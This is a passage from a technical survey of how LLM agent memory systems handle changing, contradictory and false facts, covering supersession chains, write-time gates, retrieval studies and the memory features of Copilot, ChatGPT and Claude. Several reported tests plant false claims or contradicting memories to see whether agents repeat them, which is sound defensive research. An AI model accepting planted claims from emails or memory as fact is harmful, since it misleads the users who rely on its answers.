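The method works only when a relation has one value at a time, such as the port for a service that runs on only one. It doesn't suit the languages Alice speaks, because learning German does not cancel her French. It also needs statements that break cleanly into three parts. For other text, MemStrata falls back on similarity and a language model, and drops only exact duplicates. An earlier version that merged near-duplicates more aggressively had 62% accuracy on questions about unchanging project facts, compared with 82%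 for the final version, although the final version also showed the model the original sentences.

Margalit and colleagues propose checking for contradictions before rejecting duplicates. *CIG* (2026), a study of how much new information speakers add to a discussion, describes such a procedure. The procedure uses similarity only to find related entries, and a language model then judges whether the new claim entails the old one, is entailed by it, or contradicts it. A new claim that contradicts the old entry replaces it, and a more specific one is merged into it.

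*AIM* (2026) leaves the whole decision to a model. The model is given all the entries it may compare and chooses whether to create an entry, update an outdated one or do nothing. Calling a model for every candidate gives up much of what SAGE saves. A compromise would be to call the model only for candidates that closely resemble an entry but contain a different name, number or date. This would miss changes such as an added "no longer", unless the rule also looked for those words.

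Models also make mistakes here. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) describes a system in which a model judges whether a new fact duplicates an old one. If the model classifies it as a duplicate, the system keeps the old version, which is often more general, and can lose an amount or quantity that only the new version contained. *MELD* (2026), a protocol for merging the memories of several agents, blocks a merge if it detects a contradiction. If it misses one, the merge goes ahead, but MELD keeps the duplicate and marks it as deprecated, so the information is not lost.

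### Novelty and truth

Checking for contradictions before novelty protects true corrections but can also let false ones through. If the memory writer misreads a date and produces "Alice graduated in 2015", the new entry contradicts the stored year, 2012, and would replace it, so the system still has to check the new date against the conversation.

A novelty check cannot tell whether a fact is true. As Zhang and Li point out, the wrong year is as novel as the right one. A made-up fact may score even higher. If the model that writes the memories invents a job at Google for a user who has never discussed work, nothing in the store resembles it. A fact that the user has confirmed several times gets the lowest score, although repetition is some evidence that it is still true. MemStrata keeps that evidence by reinforcing the existing entry when the fact is repeated.

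A novelty check can block a false statement, such as when the store already holds the correct year, 2012, and a new entry gives 2015. But if 2015 had been stored first, the same check would have blocked the correct year.

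## Replacing and archiving entries when facts change

Once a system recognises that a candidate contradicts a stored entry, it has to decide what to do with both versions. Suppose the store has held "Alice is an admin" since 3 March. On 10 June, a colleague tells the agent that Alice is now a viewer, the lowest access level. The system has four main options:

- **Overwrite.** The system replaces "admin" with "viewer", and a later session sees only the new role. The agent can't tell whether Alice was entitled to delete an account in April. If the colleague was wrong, the store no longer holds the right answer.
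- **Keep both.** A later session may retrieve either entry or both, and the model has to choose. As Poikarayil and colleagues found, an outdated statement in the prompt can mislead it badly.
- **Link.** The system adds "viewer", marks "admin" as replaced by it and moves the old entry to an archive. This is called supersession. A later session sees "viewer" by default but can look up the old role when a question is about the past.
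- **Hold.** The system sets the new claim aside until more evidence arrives. Until then, a later session sees "admin", ideally with a warning that the role is in dispute. If Alice really has lost the role, the agent may keep granting her requests.

### When the higher score wins

When a candidate conflicts with a stored entry, A-MAC favours the version with the higher score. But the score measures how worthwhile an entry is to store, and of its five signals, only recency has much to do with which version is current. Usefulness and type will usually be the same for both versions. Confidence is higher for the version closer to the speaker's wording, and novelty is higher for the older one.

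A-MAC's published algorithm does not specify when to calculate the old entry's score, and the timing can change which entry wins. In a hypothetical example with equal weights of 0.2, the admin and viewer entries both score 0.8 for usefulness, 0.8 for confidence and 0.9 for type. The admin entry scores 0.9 for novelty and the viewer entry scores 0.1.

| Version | Recency | Total score |
|---|---|---|
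| Admin, scored on 3 March | 1 | 0.88 |
| Viewer, scored on 10 June | 1 | 0.72 |
| Admin, scored again on 10 June | 0 | 0.68 |

A-MAC keeps the old role unless it recalculates the old entry's score. If it does, the new role replaces the old one, because the recency score halves every 69 hours and is almost zero after 99 days. Even with recalculation, A-MAC would reject a change made within the first week, because the old entry would still have too much of its recency score. The rule would therefore tend to reject quick corrections of fresh mistakes.

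Zhang and colleagues write that A-MAC keeps the higher-scoring of two conflicting versions, but their printed algorithm keeps both when the newer one scores lower and merges them when it scores higher. It is unclear what a merger of "admin" and "viewer" should contain.

Many contradictions would never reach this rule, because A-MAC checks for conflicts only above a similarity of 0.85. The contradictory statements in Yadav's labelled pairs had an average similarity below that threshold.

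### Keeping the old version

*Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* proposes linking versions of an entry in a chain. When a new entry updates an old one, each stores a pointer to the other, and the old entry moves to an archive outside normal retrieval. If Alice went from editor to admin to viewer, the agent reads the last entry in the chain for her current role and the entry before it for her previous role.

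The paper tested this with 50 concepts that each had three versions. With chains, the system answered every question about earlier values correctly. With a store that overwrote old values, it answered none. Both results follow from the design. Overwriting deletes the earlier value, so no model could retrieve it, whereas a chain keeps the value and the system only has to follow a pointer to it.

The method assumes that the system has correctly matched each new statement to the entry it updates, but making that match is the harder problem. If the system fails to connect the two statements about Alice's role, both stay active. It may also confuse two people called Alice and archive a true entry, although someone can still restore it.

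The archive also holds candidates that the gate rejected, so the system can promote them later if they turn out to matter. A wrong rejection therefore does less harm than in a system that discards candidates. But when a user asks the agent to forget something, the system has to delete it from the archive as well.

### Recording when a fact was true

A chain gives the order of versions but not necessarily when each was true. People often mention a change some time after it happens, so *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) gives every fact four dates. Two record when the fact started and stopped being true, and two record when the system added it and marked it as no longer valid.

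Suppose the colleague says on 10 June that Alice has been a viewer since 1 June. Zep would store:

| Fact | True from | True until | Added | Marked invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is an admin | 3 March | 1 June | 3 March | 10 June |
| Alice is a viewer | 1 June | – | 10 June | – |

From the dates, an auditor could see that Alice was a viewer on 5 June but the agent's memory still listed her as an admin, which explains why the agent granted her an admin request that day. Zep also keeps the original messages and links each fact to those it came from.

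Zep uses a language model to check each new fact for conflicts with related stored facts. If two contradictory facts overlap in time, Zep sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date. It always gives priority to the new information, so a false report can lead it to mark a true fact as outdated. Zep keeps the old fact and its source, but by default a later session would treat the false one as current.

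### Holding a disputed fact

*Truth-Maintained Memory Agent*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, describes a system that stores information in four places: working memory, summaries, an archive and a "flagged bin" for disputed claims. The bin keeps these claims out of ordinary memory without discarding them. The paper reports fewer false memories and better answers, but these results are for the whole system, which also filters its input and checks statements for truth.

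*MoM* (2026) tested holding conflicting entries more directly. In each of 140 cases, two reports gave different locations for the same object, with nothing to indicate which was newer or more reliable. Eight distracting messages followed, then a check that established the correct location. MoM recorded both locations as contested and reported the conflict whenever it was questioned before the check. After the check, it answered 97.9% of questions correctly.

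A plain store of all the reports did much worse. The model detected the conflict 96.4% of the time but answered only 57.1% of questions correctly after the check. Graphiti, the engine inside Zep, kept both reports valid in only 10.7% of cases. Its answers matched the true location 50% of the time before the check, the same rate as guessing, and 39.3% of the time after it.

The deciding evidence always arrived in this test, but in practice it may never arrive, so an agent also needs a policy for acting while a fact is in dispute. *RegimeCouncil* (2026) learns such a policy from task outcomes. Whenever an outcome becomes known, it compares the answer that used memory with one that did not. If only one fact seems to have changed, the system stops using it, but if many have changed together, as when a company reassigns everyone's roles, it stops using the whole store.

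*MemTX* (2026) treats a new entry as provisional and keeps the agent from taking irreversible actions until the entry has matured. An access-control agent could follow a similar policy by using the lower of two disputed access levels. Wrongly refusing Alice's request would delay her, but wrongly granting it could let her delete an account that may be impossible to recover.

### Revising entries that depend on the change

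If the store also says that Alice approves the weekly releases, her move to the viewer role makes that entry doubtful too. A search for similar entries may miss this knock-on conflict. CUPMEM, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built alongside the STALE benchmark, looks for such conflicts at write time.

CUPMEM sorts facts about a user into ten areas, such as health, work and transport, which it divides into 33 narrower slots. A slot such as home city holds one current value, while others can hold several. After each session, CUPMEM goes through three steps:

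1. It extracts statements about the user's current circumstances and updates the matching slots.
2. A language model predicts which other areas the change could affect. For a broken leg, it should check transport as well as health. CUPMEM also examines a limited number of entries elsewhere, in case the prediction misses something.
3. For each old entry it finds, a model decides whether to keep it, archive it, replace it or mark the current value as unknown.

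The "unknown" marker suits the user who cycled to work, then broke a leg and has not said how they get there now. If a later question assumes that the user still cycles, CUPMEM finds the marker and rejects the assumption. Archived entries remain available as history.

The table averages each system's scores over the two kinds of conflict in STALE. CUPMEM, like the other memory systems, ran on GPT-4o mini.

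| System | Noticing the change | Rejecting a false premise | Acting on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPMEM | 90% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22% | 63% | 55.2% |
| LightMem | 37% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |

CUPMEM greatly improved on its underlying model but did worse than Gemini at acting on a change. One reason may be that an agent can know an old fact no longer holds without knowing what to recommend instead.

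The first two columns may also overstate how well CUPMEM detects changes. Every STALE scenario contains a change, so the right answer to a question such as "Does the user still cycle to work?" is always some form of "probably not". A system that treated every old entry as doubtful could pass both kinds of question without detecting any changes. The scores therefore do not show how often CUPMEM retires a fact that is still true. A fairer test would also include facts that had not changed.

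CUPMEM cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem and $0.38 for A-MEM. Chao and colleagues wrote CUPMEM's list of slots without using the benchmark's scenarios and fixed it before testing. They still call CUPMEM a targeted prototype, because a preset list limits what it can track. An agent that remembers port numbers and code repositories would need a different list.

### Undoing a bad update

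*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) borrows transactions from databases, where a change either takes effect completely or leaves the data as it was. Each proposed update cites a passage, and MemTxn accepts the update only if the passage occurs in the source and contains every word of the new value in the same order.

In a test on 12 items from LongMemEval, MemTxn accepted all 60 genuine values and rejected all 179 altered ones. A Qwen model doing the same job accepted 72 of the altered values and rejected three genuine ones. But the researchers had altered the values by adding a negation, changing the word order or substituting a word from outside the source. The word-order rule detects these changes, so MemTxn's perfect score is little evidence that it would catch other errors.

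The rule allows a value that leaves out part of what the source says. If the source reads "Alice is not an admin any more", the value "admin" passes because the word appears in the passage. The rule would reject a correct date if the memory writer had worked it out from "last May". Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not establish whether the source is true or whether a value belongs to the right person.

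MemTxn can also restore an earlier state. Before an update, it saves a list of the active version of each fact, and if the update goes wrong, it restores the whole list. One update can change several records, so undoing only one of them may leave the store partly old and partly new. In the hardest setting, with 64 active facts, MemTxn recovered the earlier state in all 272 runs. Undoing a single record failed in all 136 runs with partly completed updates or inconsistent records.

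In these tests, a separate detector triggers the recovery; MemTxn does not detect false facts itself. A wrong report about Alice might be discovered only weeks later, and restoring the list from before 10 June would then undo every good update since. For a single false fact, it is better to follow the version chain and reactivate the old entry.

### Letting the newest statement win

The simplest fixed rule for choosing between versions of a fact is to take the newest. Reddy and Challaram (2026) tested this rule in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (first released as *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*) on FactConsolidation, a benchmark of numbered facts in which a higher number means a newer fact. The system retrieves ten statements, and a language model lists every one that answers the question. A line of code then picks the one with the highest number. Both versions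 stay in the store because the rule runs only when the agent needs an answer.

The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-4o mini answered correctly from the same retrieved statements.

| Method | Average over four collection sizes | Largest collection |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 67.2 | 61 |
| Model lists the candidates, then picks one | 76.0 | 82 |
| Model lists the candidates, then code picks one | 78.0 | 82 |

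Most of the gain came from having the model list the candidates first. Using code for the final choice added only two points on average and nothing for the largest collection, so the results barely support the advice in the original title. The fixed rule does have practical advantages, since developers can inspect it and it always makes the same choice from the same list.

The method did not help with more natural questions. On 45 LongMemEval questions about changed facts, it got 26 right and the direct method got 29, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.45). One of the questions it missed asked for the user's previous status, and the rule always returns the latest one.

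MemTxn uses the same newest-wins rule to decide which version of a fact to give the model. On the FactConsolidation benchmark, GPT-5.4's answers had an F1 of 49 with MemTxn, compared with 32 with ordinary embedding search. But the benchmark counts the latest statement as correct even when it is false. In one item, the film director Cédric Klapisch is described first as a citizen of France and later as a citizen of Malaysia, and the expected answer is Malaysia. The benchmark therefore tests whether a system follows the rule, but doesn't test whether following it produces true answers.

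A newer statement in a conversation does not always correct an older one. The next table gives five possible messages from Wednesday 10 June. In this example, the memory writer extracts "Alice is a viewer" from each.

| Message | Alice's real role on 20 June | Role in memory |
|---|---|---|
| A real change: "Alice moved down to viewer today." | Viewer | Viewer |
| A joke: "Alice broke the build again. She's a viewer now, ha!" | Admin | Viewer |
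| A hypothetical: "Say Alice is a viewer. Could she still read the logs?" | Admin | Viewer |
| A temporary exception: "Alice is a viewer until Friday, for the audit." | Admin | Viewer |
| A mistaken correction: "Alice is a viewer, not an admin." | Admin | Viewer |

The rule gives the same result every time because its only inputs are the extracted statement and its date. The mistake with the joke and the hypothetical happens earlier, when the memory writer treats the message as a claim about Alice's role. A good support check should reject both candidates, because neither message establishes that she is a viewer. MemTxn's check would accept them because the word "viewer" appears in each message.

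The temporary exception is true, but the memory writer wrongly drops "until Friday". Even if the writer kept the end date, Zep's rule would end the admin entry on 10 June, when the viewer entry begins, and the viewer entry on 12 June. After that, the store would have no valid role for Alice unless the memory writer had also recorded her return to admin. It would be better to leave the admin entry open and let the exception take priority only while it lasts. *MemConflict* (2026), a benchmark for memory systems, similarly tests true updates separately from preferences that apply only under certain conditions.

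A mistaken correction is the hardest case because it would pass a support check. The speaker means it seriously and states it clearly, but is thinking of a different Alice. Some systems therefore consider the evidence for each version before its date. *LatticeMind* (2026) selects the claim with stronger evidence, uses recency to break ties, and calls a language model only if a tie remains.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a method that resolves conflicts between entries using recency, verified evidence and each source's past reliability in the subject, but not an agent's stated confidence. Compared with always keeping the latest entry, this method made 67.8% fewer wrong overwrites on one benchmark and 45.3% fewer on another. It also resolved fewer conflicts, which by itself would reduce wrong overwrites. Among the conflicts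 it did resolve, its accuracy was significantly better only on the second benchmark, which is synthetic.

The company's staff directory would be the best evidence of Alice's role. If the directory still lists her as an admin, the agent should keep the old entry and ask the colleague which Alice they meant.

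## Filtering when writing compared with filtering when reading

If a colleague wrongly tells an agent that Alice is now a viewer, the agent could question the claim before storing it, or later, when Alice asks for something only an admin may do.

If the agent consults its memory often, filtering at write time takes fewer model calls than filtering at read time. Suppose a write-time gate makes one call for each of 1,000 candidate entries. A read-time filter that makes one call for each of the eight entries retrieved per question reaches the same total after 125 questions, or after 1,000 if it checks all eight in one call. The gate can also run after the session, whereas the user has to wait for a read-time filter. Entries the gate rejects also cannot crowd out good ones in retrieval.

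A read-time filter can use information that arrived after an entry was stored, and its mistakes are temporary. If it wrongly rejects an entry, it may spoil one answer, but the entry is still there for the next question. Mistakes at storage last longer. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) describes a system that filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health. When the user caught a cold, the record of the cold replaced the record of the allergy.

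### A gate that scores the source

*Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* offers the most direct comparison of the two approaches. Like A-MAC, its gate compares a weighted sum with a threshold, but it uses only three scores for each candidate $K$:

$$S(K)=w_1\,s_{\text{rep}}(K)+w_2\,s_{\text{nov}}(K)+w_3\,s_{\text{src}}(K)$$

- **Reputation**, $s_{\text{rep}}$, reflects how far to trust the contributor, based on identity checks, past accuracy and institution. It has the largest weight.
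- **Novelty**, $s_{\text{nov}}$, is the same measure as in A-MAC.
- **Source reliability**, $s_{\text{src}}$, places the source in a quality tier, for example according to whether it is peer-reviewed.

The gate needs no model calls. The read-time filter in the comparison uses Claude Sonnet to rate each of eight retrieved entries for relevance and correctness before the model answers, so each question takes nine calls instead of one. The paper calls this filter Self-RAG, after a system with a specially trained critic, but the filter only prompts an ordinary model.

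The experiments mixed correct facts with false statements (distractors) about the same subjects, and asked Claude questions about them. One collection was a small artificial benchmark. The others held 73 facts from Wikipedia, 51 claims from research papers published after the model's training, and 100 invented figures for how strongly drugs bind to their targets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with four distractors per fact, then with eight.

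| Facts | No filter | Read-time filter | Write-time gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial benchmark | 16.7 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| Wikipedia | 84.9 / 72.6 | 97.3 / 95.9 | 97.7 / 97.7 |
| Recent research papers | 71.6 / 45.2 | 94.4 / 83.2 | 97.6 / 93.6 |
| Invented drug data | 63.0 / 32.0 | 95.0 / 80.2 | 98.2 / 96.6 |

The paper treats the fall from 100% to 0% on the artificial benchmark as its central finding. The fall probably results from retrieving only eight entries. With six distractors per fact, the filter still scored 100%, because the eight entries could include all six distractors and the correct fact. With eight distractors, all the retrieved entries can be distractors. Retrieving 20 entries might have prevented the fall, although the filter would then have needed 20 calls per question. Each result on this benchmark also comes from a single run, and a score of 16.7%, or one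 in six, suggests that a run had very few questions.

The other three collections are better evidence because each result comes from three to five runs. With eight distractors, the gate led by 2 points on Wikipedia, 10 on the research papers and 16 on the drug data. The less Claude knew about a subject from its training, the worse it was at recognising false statements. For example, it cannot tell by reasoning alone that a binding strength has been invented.

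The gate used scores for the sources, so it did not need to detect false statements. As the paper describes it, the read-time filter checked the passages without those scores. The two filters therefore differed in the information they used as well as in when they ran. If a store keeps each entry's source score, a search can skip low-scoring entries before ranking the rest. This would keep bad entries from crowding out good ones just as effectively as never storing them, and a developer could change the threshold later.

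Using both filters gave mixed results. On the artificial benchmark, with four distractors per fact, the gate alone scored 100% and the combination scored 93.8%, which may be a difference of one answer in 16. On Wikipedia, the combination scored highest, at 98.2%.

### When the source is a poor guide

The gate did well partly because the researchers assigned trustworthy sources to correct facts and untrustworthy sources to false ones. On the artificial benchmark, the source-reliability label alone gave 100% accuracy, reputation alone gave 94%, and novelty alone gave 58%.

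On Wikipedia facts, removing the label lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 96.4%. The paper concludes that the gate does not depend on a signal designed to track the truth, although the gate still had the reputation scores, which were also higher for correct facts. Without the label, more than half of the statements it admitted to the store were false (83 of 155). Claude's own knowledge of these well-known subjects probably helped keep the answers accurate.

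Another test attributed some false facts to trusted sources. Accuracy fell from 98% to 78% when 5% of trusted sources were wrong, and to 30% when 30% were wrong. These figures are rough because each of the five runs covered only ten subjects, but they show that the method relies heavily on good source records.

The size of the store mattered less than the share of false statements in it. In another test, the researchers added 50 drug facts at a time, each with four distractors. As the unfiltered store grew from 250 to 2,500 entries, accuracy fell from 68% to 63%. The gated store grew to about 496 entries, and accuracy fell from 100% to 97%.

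All of these tests used the kind of facts found in documents, where facts come from many sources. In a personal assistant's memory, most facts come from one user. If the memory has Alice's employer right but her graduation year wrong, and both facts came from the same source, source reputation cannot tell them apart. Source reputation also cannot catch a memory writer that changes a date, unless the system scores the writer as a source.

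Source scores are more useful when an agent also reads email or web pages. Distrusting those sources protects the agent from planted claims but also makes it reject some true facts. While preparing the test for *Ground Truth First*, Spencer gave a model the complete messages and asked it 220 questions. It failed five because it declined to assert facts supported only by someone else's message, such as a relative's email.

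### Evidence that retrieval matters more

Other research suggests that developers should focus on retrieval. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested all nine combinations of three ways of writing memory and three ways of searching it, using GPT-5-mini on 1,540 LoCoMo questions. In the combined search shown in the table, a language model picks the best five from the pooled results of embedding search and keyword search.

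| What the system stored | Embedding search | Keyword search | Combined search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation, three turns at a time | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts, as in Mem0 | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| A summary of each session | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |

Yuan and colleagues report that average accuracy varied by 20 points between search methods but by only 3 to 8 points between ways of writing memories. However, their results show a difference between ways of writing of 8 points with embedding or combined search, and 13 with keyword search. Most of the 20-point difference between search methods comes from the poor performance of keyword search. Switching from embedding search to combined search added only 3 to 5 points, less than the difference between ways of writing. For a developer who already uses embeddings, these results suggest that the way of writing matters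 more than the search method, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

Storing the original conversation did best with two of the three search methods, but it had an advantage because each search returned five items, which could be 15 turns of dialogue or five short facts. The study also traced most wrong answers to retrieval, but its definition of a retrieval failure includes cases where the store lacked the necessary detail, so some of those failures happened during writing.

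*SmartSearch* (Derehag, Calva and Ghiurau, 2026) also keeps the original conversation and uses no language model to write memory. It searches for words from the question, giving names the most weight, and two small models then rank the passages it finds. On LoCoMo, the search found 98.6% of the necessary evidence, but without ranking, only 22.5% of that evidence fitted within the limit on text given to the answering model. Better ranking and a change to the answer prompt together raised accuracy from 76.8% to 91.9%.

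SmartSearch scored 88.4% on the version of LongMemEval with 115,000-token histories. Memora, which uses a language model to organise memory as it arrives, scored 87.4%, and Mem0 scored 66.4%. Memora did better than SmartSearch on facts that had changed (97.4% against 93.6%) and on questions about time (89.5% against 82.7%). A store of original messages contains every outdated statement, so the answering model has to work out which statements are current.

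Neither study planted false entries, and both left out the questions that a system should decline to answer, which are the most likely to expose an invented memory. The memory writer that Yuan and colleagues used may well have made mistakes, but they did not count them. The two studies therefore test whether rewriting conversation into facts is worthwhile, but they cannot show whether adding a gate is worthwhile.

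Storing only the original messages avoids some of the errors that a gate is meant to catch, because there is no memory writer to invent a job or drop a hedge. The answering model can still misread the messages, and users' own mistakes remain.

### What happens as a history grows

Spencer argues that these studies used histories too short for differences in how agents write to memory to affect the results. To test this, Spencer used a program to generate facts about fictional users, with start dates, end dates and sources, then had a language model write chats and emails containing them. Because the facts came first, the correct answers did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the conversations.

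Six of the users had nine weeks of history. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions about them after three, six and nine weeks, using one of four kinds of memory:

- **A curated summary.** A language model maintains a text of limited length and removes the least important material when it runs out of space.
- **An embedding store.** The system keeps all records and retrieves the most similar ones.
- **A graph.** The system keeps all facts and links them to their sources. It records a statement in a received email as a claim by the sender, not as a fact.
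- **A layered memory.** This combines the graph with records of events, a summary of limited length and a separate search for each question.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, along with results for a model that read the whole history.

| Memory | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated summary | 81.2 | 79.6 | 78.4 |
| Embedding store | 75.3 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| Graph | 75.9 | 79.0 | 90.4 |
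| Layered memory | 80.2 | 85.8 | 93.2 |
| Whole history | 82.4 | 85.8 | 88.9 |

The design of a memory mattered more over time, as the gap between the best and worst memory grew from 6 points to 19. But the wider gap doesn't support discarding more at storage. The curated summary had to discard the most, and its accuracy on questions about the earliest material fell from 96% to 72%. The graph kept that material, and its accuracy on the same questions rose to 100%.

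It is also unclear whether any memory worked better than reading the whole history. At week nine, a second judge from a different company scored the whole history at 84% and the layered memory at 80%. The layered memory's advantage was that it needed about half as much text. Spencer has released it as a software library called Veracium.

What each design throws away probably explains the disagreement with Yuan and Derehag better than the length of the histories does. Spencer's longest histories were only about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 20,000 for a typical LoCoMo conversation and 115,000 for the LongMemEval histories in the SmartSearch test. The curated summary failed because it had a fixed size, and a store of original messages has no such limit.

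Spencer also checked what two memory writers had recorded about 11 users with shorter histories. When the record of a fact was distorted or missing, the agent got the related question wrong 24.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% when the record was good. This doesn't show that bad records caused the wrong answers, since some facts may be hard both to record and to answer questions about. The 24.2% also combines distorted facts with missing ones, and a stricter gate would remove some of the distorted facts but add to the missing ones.

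Unlike the other two studies, this one included false claims. Each of 14 users received an email with a planted claim, such as a demand for payment, and the agent answered a question about it three times. With the graph, the agent never repeated a planted claim as fact. It also never did so when it read the whole history, because the original emails still showed who had written them. The curated summary and the layered memory each failed on 2 of the 14 claims. With only 14 claims, even zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 19%.

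In these tests, the graph accepted the emails and recorded who had made each claim, so the answering model could decide how to use it. Labels were less reliable. In a related test, the agent still repeated a claim that the store had marked as unconfirmed, much as Kwon found with labels beside confident sentences.

### Repairing the answer

A check can run even later than retrieval, after the model has drafted its answer, as does the one Sun and He added on the STALE benchmark. For example, when a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin asks for weekend ideas, the draft might suggest places near Seattle.

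1. A model lists what the draft and the question assume about the user, and compares each assumption with the dated memory entries.
2. It then works in the opposite direction. It lists the facts about the user that have changed and checks whether the draft fits their current values.
3. A model proposes specific changes, such as Seattle to Austin, with a quotation for the old value and another for the new one.
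4. Ordinary code checks that each quotation closely matches a single entry and that the entry with the new value has the later date.
5. If the draft depends on an outdated fact, a model rewrites it. If the memory does not settle the matter, the answer ends with a question to the user.

The check needs to start from the changed facts and then examine the draft, because an answer can depend on an old fact without stating it. When GPT-5.5 checked only the assumptions in the draft and question, it found the outdated one in 88% of cases where the question was directly about the fact, but in only 38% of open-ended requests.

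With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the full system scored 74% on STALE. An earlier version without steps 3 and 4 scored 69%, as did a control that used the same evidence and the same number of model calls but proposed no changes. The five-point gain therefore came from the proposed changes, not from extra computation.

The code in step 4 confirms where the quotations came from and which is newer, but it cannot determine whether the new fact replaces the old one. In a test, it accepted all 290 pairs of genuine, correctly dated quotations in which the newer statement did not replace the older one. The system relies on the model not to propose such pairs.

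Repair also changes answers that were already fine. When nothing about the user had changed, the full version still rewrote 80% of answers, mostly to add a question the user did not need. A version that only corrects outdated facts, without adding questions, rewrote 3% and scored 72% on STALE. The choice of model also matters. With GPT-4o mini as the checker, an earlier version lowered accuracy on LongMemEval's questions about changed facts from 82% to 58%.

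The full version costs about $0.34 per three-question STALE scenario and adds about five seconds to each answer. It brought no significant gain on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

### What deployed products check

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, checks stored facts when it uses them. GitHub (2026) explains that cleaning up the memory store would be complex and expensive, and that agents would still have to deal with differences between versions of the code when they read an entry. Copilot therefore stores each fact about a project with references to the lines of code that support it. For example, it stores the rule that three files must give the same version number along with the location of the number in each file.

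An agent's instructions tell it to look up those lines before using the rule. If the code contradicts the entry, the agent should store a corrected version. If the code still supports the entry, the agent should store it again to renew its date.

GitHub tested this by planting memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents found and corrected the errors in every case, but does not say how many cases there were. A wrong conclusion with a plausible citation would be a harder test. In a trial, real developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. The trial measured the effect of memory as a whole and did not isolate the effect of checking it.

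This method suits software because the code is an up-to-date second source, like the staff directory in Kwon's experiment. Personal preferences have no such source. According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot uses a fact about a project only after validating it, but relies on its "best judgment" to decide whether a preference still applies. It deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. This limits the build-up of old entries but could also remove a correct instruction for a task that a team does once a quarter.

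Amazon advises developers on its cloud platform, AWS, to check a model's output before saving it. *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* recommends comparing the output with reference material and rejecting or flagging it if it scores below a threshold. It also recommends having a second model judge important output, and warns against relying on a model's own report of how certain it is.

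The guide recommends these checks, but developers have to set them up. The main check runs before Amazon's memory service extracts facts from the conversation, so it cannot catch errors that the extraction introduces. For those errors, the guide suggests adding checks to the extraction prompt, which means the model that writes the memories also checks them.

For errors that get through, the guide also recommends that developers store the result of each check with the entry. If they detect a made-up fact, they should flag everything the agent wrote in the same session and warn other agents that may have read it. The memory service marks outdated entries as invalid but keeps them, so that developers can trace how an error spread.

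ChatGPT's memory relies more on rewriting. In *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that the older list of saved memories tends to become outdated. A background process now reviews past chats and updates what ChatGPT remembers. For instance, after July it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

That update prevents ChatGPT from recommending restaurants in Singapore once the user is home. But the update is an inference, because the user may have cancelled the trip without mentioning it. A strict support check would reject the new wording unless a later chat confirmed the trip. OpenAI describes tests of whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and stays current, but does not describe a check that the conversation supports each memory.

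Claude's memory filters content by type to protect privacy. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reports that, by default, Claude does not store information on subjects such as health, religion or political beliefs. Users can allow it to, and Claude then notifies them whenever it saves something on these subjects. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, some information is excluded whatever the setting, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Such a filter can exclude true facts that matter, since a food allergy could count as health information.

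Claude also picks up changes from conversation. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions that a deadline has moved, and the change carries over to the next conversation.

All of these assistants let users correct or delete at least some of their stored memories. Claude's users can view, edit and delete memories topic by topic. Copilot's users can delete their own preferences, and a project's owners can delete facts about the project. Since May 2026, Copilot's permission prompt for saving an entry has also shown whether the entry will be private or visible to all project contributors (GitHub, 2026). Administrators can switch memory off for a project, but this does not delete the existing facts.

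ChatGPT users can correct a summary of what it remembers, and an answer may list the chats, files or memories that influenced it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that both the summary and the list can be incomplete, so a user may not be able to find the false memory behind a wrong answer. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but does not delete the source. Deleting a chat may not delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, so the user has to delete both.
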